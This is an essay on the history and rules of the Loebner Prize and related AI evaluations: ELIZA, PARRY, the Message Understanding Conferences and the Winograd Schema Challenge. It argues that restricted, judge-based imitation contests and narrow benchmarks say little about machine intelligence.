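# The Loebner Prize and the design of public AI competitions: why a judged imitation contest tells us little

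## The Loebner Prize: its rules and results

The Loebner Prize was an annual artificial intelligence competition that ran from 1991 to 2019. Judges held typed conversations with computer programs and, until the final year, with hidden humans. The author of the program that seemed most human won a medal and a few thousand dollars. Hugh Loebner, the New York businessman for whom the contest was named, also promised $100,000 to the first person whose program the judges could not tell from a human, but nobody ever won it.

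The contest was based on a thought experiment by the British mathematician Alan Turing, and publicity for the first event presented it as the first real trial of his idea. Many academics disliked the contest. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1994) argued that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome. Shieber, a Harvard computer scientist, had refereed the first contest and discussed the rules with the people who wrote them.

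### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss, with a question about a game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of a questioner, who sends them typewritten questions and has to work out which of them is the woman. The man tries to mislead the questioner and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the questioner would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place. What people now call the Turing test leaves gender out, and the questioner has to say which of two hidden parties is a human and which is a machine. In the Loebner contests, the questioner is called the judge and the hidden human is called a confederate.

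Typing hides the voice and the face, and it leaves the judge free to raise almost any subject. Turing's specimen questions ask for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, the sum of two five-figure numbers and a move in a chess endgame. (The specimen answer to the sum arrives after thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, which is about what one would expect of a person.)

Turing treated success in the game as enough to show intelligence, but he did not treat failure as showing the lack of it. A man who pretended to be a calculating machine would give himself away at once by being slow and inaccurate at arithmetic. Similarly, a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a man does. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it gives no reason to doubt the result if a machine does play the game well.

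Turing also forecast that in about fifty years programmers would be able to make a computer play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. The machine would then win at least 30 per cent of games, which could still be well short of the 50 per cent it would win if questioners guessed at random. People have often misread this forecast. In *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), which includes chapters by several people who ran or entered the Loebner contests, Robert Epstein writes that Turing predicted machines would fool the average questioner most of the time. Others have taken the 30 per cent as a pass mark, but Turing set no such mark. The standard in his original question was how often the man fools the questioner.

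The Loebner Prize tested existing computers, a kind of trial that Turing had considered in his 1950 paper and put aside. The suggestion was to try the experiment at once, with a number of questioners and the computers then available, and compile statistics. Turing was asking whether there are imaginable computers that would do well, and a trial of existing ones would not answer that.

### ELIZA and its method

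Most of what the early entrants did goes back to ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wrote between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, plays a psychotherapist of Carl Rogers's school, who repeats patients' statements back to them as questions. In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained that keywords in the typed sentence trigger rules that take the sentence apart, and that other rules assemble a reply from the pieces.

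*Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers* (2024) describes the steps in more detail. The program first swaps certain words, such as "I" and "you", then finds the highest-ranked keyword in the sentence. Each keyword has a list of templates, which the program tries in order until one fits. If none fits, it moves to the next keyword. The template that fits picks out parts of the sentence, and a matching rule inserts them into a prewritten reply.

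In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, a woman types that her boyfriend made her come here. The program changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you" and replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here". Later she types that she needs some help, and the program asks what it would mean to her if she got some help. Richard Wallace, who later won the Loebner Prize three times, points out in the volume by Epstein and colleagues that the same question works just as well with money, food or love in place of help. When she mentions her mother, the program asks to hear about her family, though nothing in it represents a boyfriend, a mother or a need.

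The sample conversation is genuine output, or very nearly. *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025) describes running early code found in Weizenbaum's archives with the script he had printed in 1966, after correcting some typing errors. The program reproduced the published conversation except in two places.

### How the prize began

Epstein, a psychologist and an old friend of Loebner's, recalls that Loebner first proposed an annual Turing test in 1985. Four years later Epstein was executive director of the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies, a research centre in Massachusetts, and he set up the competition there. Loebner, a manufacturer of theatre equipment, pledged the $100,000 prize and some money for expenses from his company. The National Science Foundation and the Sloan Foundation paid most of the cost of the event, about $80,000 by Shieber's figures. Loebner required that a contest be held every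 year and that somebody win a prize at each one.

A committee spent nearly two years on the rules. Daniel Dennett took over as chairman, and the other members included Weizenbaum and Dennett's fellow philosopher W. V. Quine. They soon gave up Turing's arrangement of one machine against one human. With several programs in the contest, each would have needed its own human opponent. The comparison would have been fair only if those opponents were equally good, and the committee saw no way to guarantee that. The judges also could not have ranked the programs against one another from separate pairs. So the committee decided that every judge should talk to every terminal, with programs behind some and human confederates behind the rest.

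The committee also knew that no program of the time could pass as human under open questioning, so it wrote two rules to protect the programs. Judges had to keep to a single topic at each terminal, and they had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". These limits made the contest a restricted test. Turing's argument depends on open questioning, so the limits removed much of its force, but the committee meant them only for the early years. Epstein remembers talk of an open test every fifth year or so.

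The committee planned two prizes. The best program each year would earn a small sum and a bronze medal. The $100,000 would go to the first program whose median rank in an unrestricted test equalled or beat that of a human confederate, and the contest would then end.

By 2003 the prize had three tiers (Salon, 2003). Each year, the program the judges thought best won a bronze medal and $2,000. The winner of a "limited" Turing test would receive a silver medal and $25,000, and the winner of a "full" one, whose criteria Salon found a little vague, would receive a gold medal and $100,000. As Wallace understood the rules, the judges had to rank a program above half of the human confederates for it to win silver. For gold, Loebner required a program that could also deal with pictures and sound, though Wallace adds that nobody had yet written the rules for such a contest. A program that conversed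 in text well enough to win $100,000 under the committee's plan would have won about a quarter of that under Loebner's.

### The 1991 contest

The first contest took place at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The museum's press releases mentioned more than 130 requests for application materials. When Discover (1992) asked how many programs people had submitted, Epstein would say only that there were not many more than the six the committee accepted.

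The judges and confederates were members of the public who answered a newspaper advertisement that asked for little beyond the ability to type. The committee wanted people without expertise in computer science. According to Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, forty people replied, and at the interview they talked to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires connecting it to anything. More than half said afterwards that they had been talking to a human.

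The plan was for ten terminals, six running programs and four operated by human confederates, but three rented IBM computers could not communicate with the judges' room. After almost two hours of repairs, the committee gave up on them and started with two confederates, so ten judges faced eight terminals. The programs' topics were Burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, whimsical conversation, dissatisfactions in relationships, and second-grade school subjects. The two confederates were Cynthia Clay, a writer, who talked about Shakespeare, and Lisette Gozo, who talked about women's clothing.

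The late start also left the judges less time. Shieber reports that the organisers cut each conversation from about fifteen minutes to about seven because the press had deadlines. Epstein says the judges changed terminals about every 13 minutes, but the two figures may measure different things. Ten judges sharing eight terminals need at least ten rounds for every judge to use every terminal. Ten rounds of seven minutes take 70 minutes, but the time stamps on the published extracts cover about 104. Either the conversations ran longer than Shieber thought or the changeovers were slow.

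Each judge filled in one form, listing the letters of the eight terminals in a row from least human to most human. The judge then drew a line across the row to separate the terminals they thought were computers, on the left, from those they thought were human, on the right. A line after the fifth letter, for example, meant that the judge thought three of the terminals were human. The order alone decided the prize, and the committee collected the line only as a record of each judge's guesses about which terminals were human.

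Both humans ranked above all six programs. The top program was "whimsical conversation", a version of Joseph Weintraub's PC Therapist. Weintraub, an independent programmer from New York, received $1,500 and the bronze medal.

The lines attracted more attention. The ten judges gave sixty verdicts on programs, and in eight of them they called a program human. Five of the eight were for Weintraub's program, so half the judges had taken it for a person, and one newspaper ran the headline "Computer fools half of human panel". Another two were for the relationships program, which Kenneth Colby had entered with Peter Colby. Kenneth Colby had written PARRY, an imitation of a paranoid patient, in the 1970s. The last was for the program that talked like a seven-year-old. Several judges also took Clay for a computer, at least one of them because no human would know so much about Shakespeare.

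The transcripts are less impressive than the headline. When a judge asked the dry-martini program what gin is made of, it replied that it was not sure, and it handled the next four questions no better. Weintraub's program used similar methods to much greater effect. One judge wrote that it had been a long day, that it was time for some fun and that the weather was not very pleasant, then asked whether the terminal knew any jokes. The program produced a stock line about the weather and asked why the judge needed to tell it "now you think you're ready for some fun". Shieber observes that the first half of this reply needed only a keyword, and that the second half is the judge's own sentence with the pronouns changed, just as ELIZA would have done. The program also imitated the rhythm and slips of human typing, which Epstein considers one reason for its success. The other reason was the topic,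 since judges who expect whimsy will forgive a good deal of nonsense.

The equipment failure may have caused some of the errors. The organisers had told the judges that at least two terminals were human and at least two were computers. With only two confederates left, a judge who mistook one of them for a computer had to label a program human to follow the instruction. Shieber thought this might explain one or two of the eight errors, which leaves at least six that it doesn't explain. Epstein replied, in a 1992 message that Shieber prints, that it could have forced at most two errors, and that two judges had ignored the instruction anyway and judged only one terminal to be human.

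The people in the auditorium, who followed the conversations on large screens, did better than the judges. Of the 77 who handed in forms, only five labelled Weintraub's program a human, and only five labelled Clay a computer. The audience ranked the top three terminals in the same order as the judges. Unlike the judges, they could talk to one another, so their forms are not 77 independent opinions.

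### Where the accounts of 1991 differ

The contest was public and its transcripts were printed, but accounts of it disagree on simple facts, including how many judges mistook Clay for a computer. Shieber, Discover and Epstein's chapter all say three. Seibel, who bought the transcripts from the museum and interviewed Clay, says two. In the 1992 message, Epstein also writes that two judges mistook a confederate for a computer. Three seems the better figure, since Seibel ranks Clay as the most human of all, while Shieber and Epstein both give that place to Gozo. But Epstein had the score sheets and still gave both figures.

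He is also inconsistent about the judges' rankings. In the message, he says that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person ranked it above at least one confederate, but in the chapter he names only two such judges. Shieber and Epstein do agree that only three of the six programs fooled any judges. One fooled five judges, another fooled two, and the third fooled a single judge.

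A disagreement about the scoring rule could have mattered more. Shieber writes that the prize went to the program with the highest average rank. Epstein says it went to the one with the highest median rank, as does Hutchens (1997) in *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*. Epstein supports this by quoting his own memo from May 1991, but the word "median" is an insertion in square brackets, so we can't tell from the quotation what the memo originally said.

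The two rules, median rank and mean rank, can pick different winners. Suppose that ten judges rank eight terminals, with 8 as the most human. Six judges give program A rank 6 and the other four give it rank 1, while all ten give program B rank 5. A wins on the median, 6 to 5, but its mean is (6 × 6 + 4 × 1) / 10 = 4, so B wins on the mean. A program that most judges rank high and the rest rank very low does better under the median than under the mean. Every account of the 1991 contest puts Weintraub's program ahead of the other machines, so the dispute casts no doubt on who won.

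### How the format changed

Weintraub won again in December 1992, when only three programs took part. Shieber notes that Weintraub's program used the same strategy as before, this time on the topic "men vs. women". Topics were still restricted when Education Week (1994) described the contest. Judges had to stick to subjects such as abortion, pets or custom cars, and referees walked around the room to enforce this.

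The original committee ran the first four contests. While it was planning the fifth, Loebner asked for rule changes that its members found objectionable, and the committee disbanded. From 1995 on, the judges could ask about anything they liked. According to Hutchens, the programs performed considerably worse that year. Hutchens attributes this to both the unrestricted questions and the judges, who all worked in the computer industry, most of them as journalists. Both changed at once, so we cannot tell from the 1995 result how much each contributed.

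Later organisers changed the format repeatedly. *College hosts computer IQ contest* (The Dartmouth, 2000) describes a version in which the judges ranked programs and humans in a single list and also rated their "responsiveness" and "human quality". Loebner describes another, from the years when he ran the contest himself. The table shows the main stages.

| Year | Format and judging | Time for conversation |
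|---|---|---|
| 1991 | One set topic per terminal; ten members of the public rank six programs and two humans and draw a line | About 7 minutes each (15 planned) |
| 1995 | Any topic; judges from the computer industry | — |
| 2000 | Any topic; judges rank and rate six programs and four humans | About 15 minutes each |
| 2003 | Any topic; judges talk to one party at a time | 5 minutes each |
| 2004 | Judges compare a program with a human and split 100 points between them | 20 minutes or more per pair |
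| 2008 | Twelve judges talk to a program and a human at once, on a split screen | 5 minutes per pair |
| 2010–2018 | Program and human at once | 25 minutes per pair |
| 2019 | Members of the public talk to programs they know to be programs, and vote; no confederates | Open sessions over four days |

In 2004 the contest returned to Turing's paired comparisons. Loebner had used numerical ratings until then, but he came to think that they forced a false order on the programs. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A must score higher than C, yet a judge comparing A and C directly might well find C more human. Under the new method, judges split a hundred points between the two members of each pair. Some split them 99 to 1 and others 55 to 45, so the first group would have counted for far more in a simple total. Loebner proposed converting the points to rankings to remove this difference.

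### Later winners and results

Twenty-nine contests produced fourteen winners.

| Programmer | Winning programs | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Weintraub | PC Therapist | 1991, 1992, 1993, 1995 |
| Thomas Whalen | TIPS | 1994 |
| Jason Hutchens | HeX | 1996 |
| David Levy | Converse, Do-Much-More | 1997, 2009 |
| Robby Garner | Albert One | 1998, 1999 |
| Richard Wallace | A.L.I.C.E. | 2000, 2001, 2004 |
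| Kevin Copple | Ella | 2002 |
| Juergen Pirner | Jabberwock | 2003 |
| Rollo Carpenter | George, Joan | 2005, 2006 |
| Robert Medeksza | Ultra Hal | 2007 |
| Fred Roberts | Elbot | 2008 |
| Bruce Wilcox | Suzette, Rosette, Rose | 2010, 2011, 2014, 2015 |
| Mohan Embar | Chip Vivant | 2012 |
| Steve Worswick | Mitsuku | 2013, 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019 |

Four people, Weintraub, Wallace, Wilcox and Worswick, won sixteen of the twenty-nine prizes. Some of them kept winning with much the same program. Wallace's A.L.I.C.E., for instance, works like ELIZA, matching what the judge types against stored patterns. Wallace says it has about 41,000 patterns, compared with about 200 in the original ELIZA, and he wrote many of the replies after seeing what visitors to the program's website typed.

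None of these programs won silver. In 2001 ten judges compared eight programs with two human confederates, and one judge ranked A.L.I.C.E. above one of the humans. With only two humans in the contest, a program had to beat just one of them to win silver, but Wallace believed that every judge would have had to rank A.L.I.C.E. that high. In the volume by Epstein and colleagues, Loebner writes that the winning programs in the years he directed the contest were clearly not human, and that the same programs would have won without any confederates.

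Loebner's account of 2004, when A.L.I.C.E. won for the third time, also shows how easily the human side of the comparison could go wrong. He had asked every entrant to supply software for the confederates to type on, to save himself the trouble of finding it. At least one of these programs was defective and garbled the messages between judge and human. Loebner points out that such a fault makes the competing machine look better than it is. He announced that he would provide the software himself starting in 2006.

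The best-known later result comes from the 2008 contest at the University of Reading. More than a hundred judges had tried thirteen entries in a preliminary round over the summer, and five programs appeared in the final. Each of the twelve final judges had five minutes for two simultaneous conversations, one with a program and one with a human, or about two and a half minutes for each. Three judges took Fred Roberts's program Elbot for the human. Two other programs, Eugene Goostman and Ultra Hal, each deceived one judge. Elbot scored 25 per cent, and one more judge would have taken it past the 30 per cent that people had by then come to treat as passing the Turing test, which is a very small margin for such a claim.

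The rankings could also change a lot with the panel. In 2011 the organisers added a second panel of junior judges, who ranked Wilcox's Rosette last of the four finalists, although the adults ranked it first. Mitsuku won in 2013, came last of four in 2014 and won every contest from 2016 to 2019. By 2014 the organisers must have been using the mean rank rather than the median, because the finalists' average ranks from the four judges were 1, 2.25, 3.25 and 3.5, and the median of four whole numbers is always a whole number or ends in .5.

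The annual prize money varied; it was $1,500 in 1991 and $5,000 in 2012. From 2014 the contest was held at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre in England where Turing had worked, and the last one in the traditional form took place there in September 2018. A year later, at Swansea University, the organisers replaced the selected panel and the confederates with a public exhibition. Over four days, visitors, including schoolchildren, talked to seventeen programs and voted, as did a jury. Everybody knew they were talking only to programs. Mitsuku won for the fifth time. By 2020 the Loebner Prize had ended, and nobody had won the silver or gold medal.

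## What limiting the topic did to the test

The first Loebner rules limited each terminal to one topic and barred judges from using "trickery or guile." The committee that wrote them hoped these two rules would let a program get by with a single subject and the kind of conversation people have about it. According to Shieber, choosing judges with no expertise in computer science served the same purpose, since they were less likely to ask anything too sophisticated.

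Shieber objected to more than the ease of the contest. His argument has four steps:

1. Turing's test supports a conclusion about intelligence only if the judge can ask about anything.
2. The two rules took that freedom away, so a program could do well without being intelligent.
3. The contest might still have been worth holding as a smaller test, but limiting the topic of a conversation does not turn it into a smaller task.
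4. The contest therefore lost the point of Turing's test and gained nothing in exchange.

### Why the questions have to be open

Turing chose conversation because questions and answers can cover almost any field of human activity. An author can prepare replies for some of these fields but not all, so a program that can discuss whatever the judge raises must be doing something more general than reciting. If the judge may ask only about pets, the program may pass because its author prepared replies about pets. An anonymous reviewer of Shieber's paper listed the conditions for a meaningful test: unlimited subject matter, unlimited time, real interaction, and a judge who knows that one of the parties is a machine. Unlimited time is more than Turing asked for, since his forecast was about five-minute games, but the other three fit his description.

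Epstein told The Guardian in 1991 that the committee had changed the test as Turing would have if he were alive. Shieber doubted this, and could cite Dennett, the committee's own chairman, who had written in 1985 that placing "tacit restrictions" on the judges' questions was a common misuse of the test and often led people to drastically overestimate existing programs. The committee at least made its restrictions explicit, so careful readers could allow for them, but people who saw only the headline about the computer that fooled half the panel could not.

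### Where a topic ends

The rules were also hard to interpret. Before the 1991 contest, the committee and the referees tried to define natural conversation, and somebody suggested asking whether you might say the same thing to a stranger next to you on an aeroplane. Shieber applies this standard to the topic of Washington, DC. You might ask the stranger whether the city has any zoos, but asking whether it is bigger than a breadbasket is clearly a trick. A question about crime is fine. "Are there any dogs in Washington?" is odd, though "many dogs" sounds better. Asking whether there are many marmosets in Washington is also odd, but asking the same about the Washington zoo is acceptable.

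The limit on topics caused the same trouble. One referee thought a question about the zoo's marmosets should be out of bounds because it was not strictly about Washington. It is unclear how that referee should have ruled on questions about the city's modern buildings, its neo-Georgian architecture or its food. During the contest, a judge asked Cynthia Clay, the confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". The referees behind her were still worrying about whether to allow the question when she answered "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

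Shieber also reports that the referees had very little to do, so people can evidently keep to a topic well enough without a definition of one. The vagueness probably mattered more because it discouraged judges from asking some questions. A judge who is unsure whether a question is allowed will tend to choose a tamer one, which is easier for a program with stock replies to handle.

### Domain and task

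The third step of the argument depends on the difference between a domain, which is a subject area, and a task, which is something a person or machine has to do. Finance is a domain that includes both easy and hard tasks for a machine. Machines could already handle bank withdrawals in 1991, but when Shieber was writing, only people could reliably take down a spoken request to transfer funds. Restricting a programmer to finance therefore tells us very little about how hard the job will be. Shieber compares the topic rule to having Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating engines, build a machine that multiplied only even numbers. Babbage would still have had to build the same machine, even though it would have had half as many numbers to deal with.

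Conversation is much the same task whatever the subject. To talk sensibly about dry martinis, a program has to interpret sentences, keep track of what the judge has already said, and draw on a good deal of knowledge about bars and the people in them. The martini program of 1991 could not do this even within its narrow domain. It could not say, for example, what goes into gin.

The topic rule helped the programs in a way the committee probably didn't want. Education Week printed conversations from the third contest, in December 1993, in which one program played a psychoanalyst on the topic "bad marriage". It told the judge that under the rules it could not say anything personal about itself. When the judge complained about a wife who went out drinking and asked what to do, the program replied that its task was to help the judge speak freely about "BAD MARRIAGE". The question was on topic,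 but the program had no answer to it. The topic rule made a reply that would seem evasive in an open conversation look like a person following instructions. The program came second among the three machines.

Limiting the topic also made it harder for humans to show they were human. Five of the eight judges mistook the confederate who talked about abortion for a program. The confederate had claimed to be pro-life, then pro-choice, and finally admitted to deceiving the judge out of love for a good argument. The printed extract joins two judges' conversations, which may explain some of the contradictions. A few questions about other topics might have shown that the confederate was human, but the rule kept judges from asking them.

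### Whimsy and "PARRY's finesse"

Weintraub, who won in 1991, found a better use for the topic rule. As Shieber points out, "whimsical conversation" is a style rather than a topic, and Weintraub's program practised it as a series of non sequiturs. An irrelevant answer would be a failure in a program meant to discuss Burgundy, but in Weintraub's it passed as whimsy. Occasionally a reply happened to fit, and a judge could take it as a sign of a person, so the program got credit for its good replies without being penalised for its bad ones.

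At the press conference afterwards, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub said he would type gibberish and see whether the program repeated it word for word later. The referees had discussed that technique with the committee the night before, and it was illegal under the rule against trickery and guile. Weintraub then suggested repeating the same question several times, which was also illegal, and he could not name a permitted question that would expose the program.

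Shieber calls the entry unfalsifiable, which is slightly too strong, because five of the ten judges kept to the rules and still labelled it a computer. But they had to rely on a general impression, because the rules barred the questions that would have given them proof. Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole, used it elegantly and thoroughly deserved to win.

He named the strategy "PARRY's finesse", after the simulated paranoid patient that Colby had written twenty years earlier. The trick is to choose a part in which people expect irrelevant answers. PARRY itself was more elaborate. Colby and Hilf (1972) explain in *Can Expert Judges … Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients from a Computer Simulation of Paranoid Processes?* that the program searched each sentence for signs of hostility or goodwill. An insult raised a number for anger, a threat raised one for fear, and either raised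 one for mistrust. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered all three. The program then picked a ready-made reply from a list that suited the current levels. If it recognised nothing in the sentence, it asked what the interviewer meant, carried on with the subject or brought up a new one.

To test the program, eight psychiatrists each interviewed one real patient and one copy of the model by teletype. Colby and Hilf then posted pairs of transcripts to 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair came from a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 were right and 20 were wrong. They also asked 100 members of the Association for Computing Machinery, thinking that computer scientists would be better at spotting a program. Of the 67 who replied, 32 were right and 35 were wrong.

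Both results are close to chance, although with only 41 replies the true rate for psychiatrists could have been anywhere from about 36 to 66 per cent. The larger problem is that the experimenters did not tell the eight interviewers that a program was involved, in order "to avoid the asking of irrelevant questions". This had much the same effect as the rule against trickery and guile, because the interviewers had no reason to test for a machine and the people who knew about it could not ask questions.

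The role of a paranoid patient also excused many odd replies. In the published interview, the doctor asks the model why people stare at it, and the model replies, "What about my looks?" That would be a strange answer from most people, but from a paranoid patient it is just touchy. Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, responded with a mock announcement of his own program, a perfect simulation of an autistic patient who never responded, which he said would run on an ordinary typewriter with no computer attached.

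Colby could fairly reply that he wanted to model paranoia, so evasive answers were part of what he had to reproduce. The experiment is some evidence that he reproduced them in a short, friendly interview. But it is a very weak test of whether a machine could pass for a person, as Colby and Hilf more or less said. They wrote that the judges in an ideal test would conduct the interviews themselves, and that their 1971 model would fail it.

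### What opening the questions changed

In 1995, with open questions and more expert judges, the programs did worse than before, but Weintraub won again. The prize had to go to one of the entries, and his program, which was good at filling gaps with stock remarks, was still better than the other weak entries.

Allowing open questions in 1995 restored the condition that Turing's argument needs. But the argument is about what follows if a machine does well, and none did. Shieber had expected something like this. He thought a behavioural test of intelligence would be either too hard for anyone to win or easy enough to win with tricks, and that adjusting the Loebner rules would not help. By opening up the questions, the organisers replaced a contest that tricks could win with one that was too hard for any of the machines.

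### A narrow task with an answer key

The distinction between domain and task suggests a different remedy, choosing a narrow task and checking the answers against a key. Researchers in language processing were already doing this at the Message Understanding Conferences, which a US Navy laboratory started in 1987 with support from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Grishman and Sundheim describe the procedure in *Message Understanding Conference*. Each research group received sample messages and a description of the information to extract, and built a system to extract it. Shortly before the conference, the organisers sent out new messages. The groups ran their unchanged systems on these, and the organisers compared the output with an answer key prepared by hand.

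In 1991 and 1992 the messages were reports of terrorism in Latin America. For each attack, a system had to fill in a form with slots for the date, the place, the perpetrators, the victims and so on. The organisers used two measures:

- recall = slots filled correctly ÷ slots filled in the answer key
- precision = slots filled correctly ÷ slots the system filled

If the key has 100 filled slots and a system fills 80, 60 of them correctly, its recall is 60 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. Nobody has to decide how human the system seems, and it gets no credit for whimsy.

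Shieber thought the conferences had gone wrong anyway. Over several rounds, he wrote, the entrants had moved towards less and less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords and matching templates. The experience of SRI International, a research institute in California, supports his account. SRI entered TACITUS, a program designed to interpret the entire text, in the 1991 evaluation. Hobbs, Appelt and colleagues report in *FASTUS* that it had the highest precision of any entry but only mediocre recall, and that it took 36 hours to process 100 messages. Only about a tenth of the text in these messages was relevant, so most of the program's processing went on sentences that could not affect the score.

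For 1992 SRI replaced it with FASTUS, which looked for set patterns of phrases and ignored most of what did not match. FASTUS processed 100 messages in under 12 minutes. In its first trial its recall was 8 per cent and its precision 42 per cent. After three and a half weeks of adjustments these had risen to 44 and 57 per cent. In the official test it scored 44 per cent for recall and 55 per cent for precision. Only one of the other sixteen sites did significantly better, with a system that had been developed for more than five years.

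Grishman and Sundheim report that the organising committee for the sixth conference, in 1995, also worried that systems were relying on shallow pattern matching, and planned three extra tasks to encourage deeper methods. The committee dropped two of them because they proved too hard to define. It kept a reduced form of the third, which was to work out which phrases in a text refer to the same thing. On the main task, most entrants used chains of pattern recognisers much like SRI's and got similar scores.

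"Tricks" is a harsh word for this, though, because filling in the forms was useful work, and FASTUS did it faster and better than TACITUS. On a much simpler task in the 1995 evaluation, finding the names of people, places and organisations in newspaper articles, the top system had a recall of 96 per cent and a precision of 97 per cent, and a couple of the systems became commercial products. Hobbs and colleagues called FASTUS an information extraction system rather than a text understanding system, and warned that "the hard problems cannot be ignored forever". The scores were good evidence of how well the systems filled in forms, and would mislead only someone who took them as a measure of understanding.

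### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a replacement for the Turing test. He wanted a test that had an answer key and also measured understanding. Its best-known item begins, "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large". The program has to say whether "it" means the trophy or the suitcase. If "large" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase.

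Each item comes from a pair of sentences like this, and the program sees one of the two at random. Any rule that ignores the changed word, such as always choosing the nearest noun, is therefore right only half the time. The designers also ruled out pairs that a program could solve from loose associations between words. One rejected sentence said that a racecar passed a school bus because it was going so "fast" or "slow". A program could guess the answer for "fast" because that word often appears with "racecar". The remaining pairs seemed to require common sense, such as knowing that a large object won't fit inside a small one.

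The Winograd Schema Challenge was held only once, in 2016. *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16*, by Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz, describes two rounds and a $25,000 prize from the software company Nuance Communications. To win, a system had to score at least 90 per cent in both rounds and come within five percentage points of human performance. The first round used 60 pronoun problems, mostly from published writing. In one, a donkey wished a wart on its hind leg would disappear, "and it did". The second round was to use true Winograd schemas. *Human tests of materials for the Winograd Schema Challenge 2016*, by the same three organisers, reports that 21 people who tried the problems beforehand gave the intended answer 91 per cent of the time.

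Four teams entered six systems, which got between 19 and 29 of the 60 problems right. Unexpected punctuation had caused errors in the three systems from the University of Science and Technology of China, and with corrected files two of them got 35 right, or 58 per cent. Nobody qualified for the second round, so it was not held. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) adds that most of the other entrants had built in only the knowledge that the published examples needed, which did not help with new ones. The organisers offered the contest again in 2018, but it did not go ahead. Commonsense Reasoning, the website that hosted the rules, later announced that Nuance had withdrawn the prize.

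Language models, which learn to predict words from large amounts of text, then solved the problem quickly. A simple method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate and see which one makes the rest of the sentence more probable. In May 2019 a system by Vid Kocijan, then a graduate student, scored 72.5 per cent on a standard set of 273 items. By November another team had reached 90.1 per cent. Both systems had learned from general text before training on similar pronoun problems.

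The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted roughly this in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, one of the designers. He expected clever engineers to solve this narrow problem without addressing the larger problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the designers, concede that he was right. In their view, the challenge was easy for people and easy to score, as intended, but was not an adequate test of common sense. The designers had assumed that because people seem to use common sense to work out the pronouns, a machine would need it too, which did not follow.

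The items also had faults. Other researchers found that simple word associations would solve 37 of the 273. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the solver must decide which needs to be "repaired", a word people use of roofs far more often than of trees. Many of the items had also been on the web for years. *WinoWhat* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites a count that found 58.2 per cent of them in one large collection of training text.

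A later set called WinoGrande has about 44,000 items, filtered to remove such clues. GPT-4 scored 87.5 per cent on it, against 94 per cent for people. Gevers and colleagues reworded the sentences in one part of it so that the missing word came last, and every model they tried did worse overall. The largest Llama 2 model, for instance, fell from 78 to 70 per cent. They found that memorised items explained very little of the models' performance on WinoGrande. But they also had to change the scoring method, so the new wording may not account for the whole drop. The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the result is weak evidence about newer ones.

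*Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) compares the Winograd Schema Challenge with the Turing test, because programs could exploit weaknesses in both without showing the intelligence the tests were meant to detect. The comparison is fair, but the two failures were not equally bad. Weintraub's five votes in 1991 showed only that his program could get votes, whereas a score of 90 per cent on Winograd schemas shows that a system can usually tell what a pronoun refers to in sentences of that kind, which no program could do in 2016.

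Researchers suggested early on that systems should also have to explain their answers, but the designers left this out because they had no clear way to mark the explanations. Kocijan and colleagues now think a good test of common sense may have to be harder to score. They suggest asking free-form questions about a long document, or probing a system interactively to see how much it understands. Someone would then have to choose the questions and judge the answers, as the Loebner Prize judges did.

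## Who judged, for how long, and what they asked

The Loebner Prize judges chose the questions and assessed the answers, so each result depended on them as much as on the programs. The organisers rarely had any idea how accurate the judges were, whereas a laboratory would test a measuring instrument on known samples before trusting its readings. Every few years, the organisers also changed the kind of judge, the instructions and the time allowed.

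### Finding and instructing the judges

The 1991 committee came close to such a trial when it had applicants talk to ELIZA at the interview. The program fooled more than half of them, but the committee still drew its panel from these applicants. According to Seibel, the interviewers wanted to check that people were comfortable conversing through a computer and to see what they would ask. Rose-Ann San Martino, who became one of the ten judges, left the interview unsure whether she had been talking to a person.

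San Martino treated each terminal as "human until proven computer". Her first conversation was with Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare enthusiast, and she couldn't tell whether Clay was a person or a program because she didn't yet know how well a program could talk. Judging became easier when the program posing as a seven-year-old responded to a question about learning to read with "Acts are the way we make changes". She concluded that she could recognize programs by their repeated answers and their failure to answer questions. Those are good rules for spotting descendants of ELIZA, but she had to work them out during the contest, after some of the conversations had ended.

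Later organisers recruited different kinds of judges. Eight people from the media, including the editor of Education Week, judged the December 1993 contest, and each had a ten-minute and an eight-minute conversation with every terminal. Computer journalists judged the 1995 contest. Brian Christian, an American writer who was a confederate in the 2009 contest in Brighton, recalls in *Mind vs. Machine* (2011) that the panel was a psychologist, a linguist, a computer scientist and the host of a British technology show. Each judge typed to two hidden parties for five minutes each, then had ten minutes to decide. These panels were better qualified than the one in 1991, but the psychiatrists who read the PARRY transcripts had shown that a relevant profession does not guarantee good judging.

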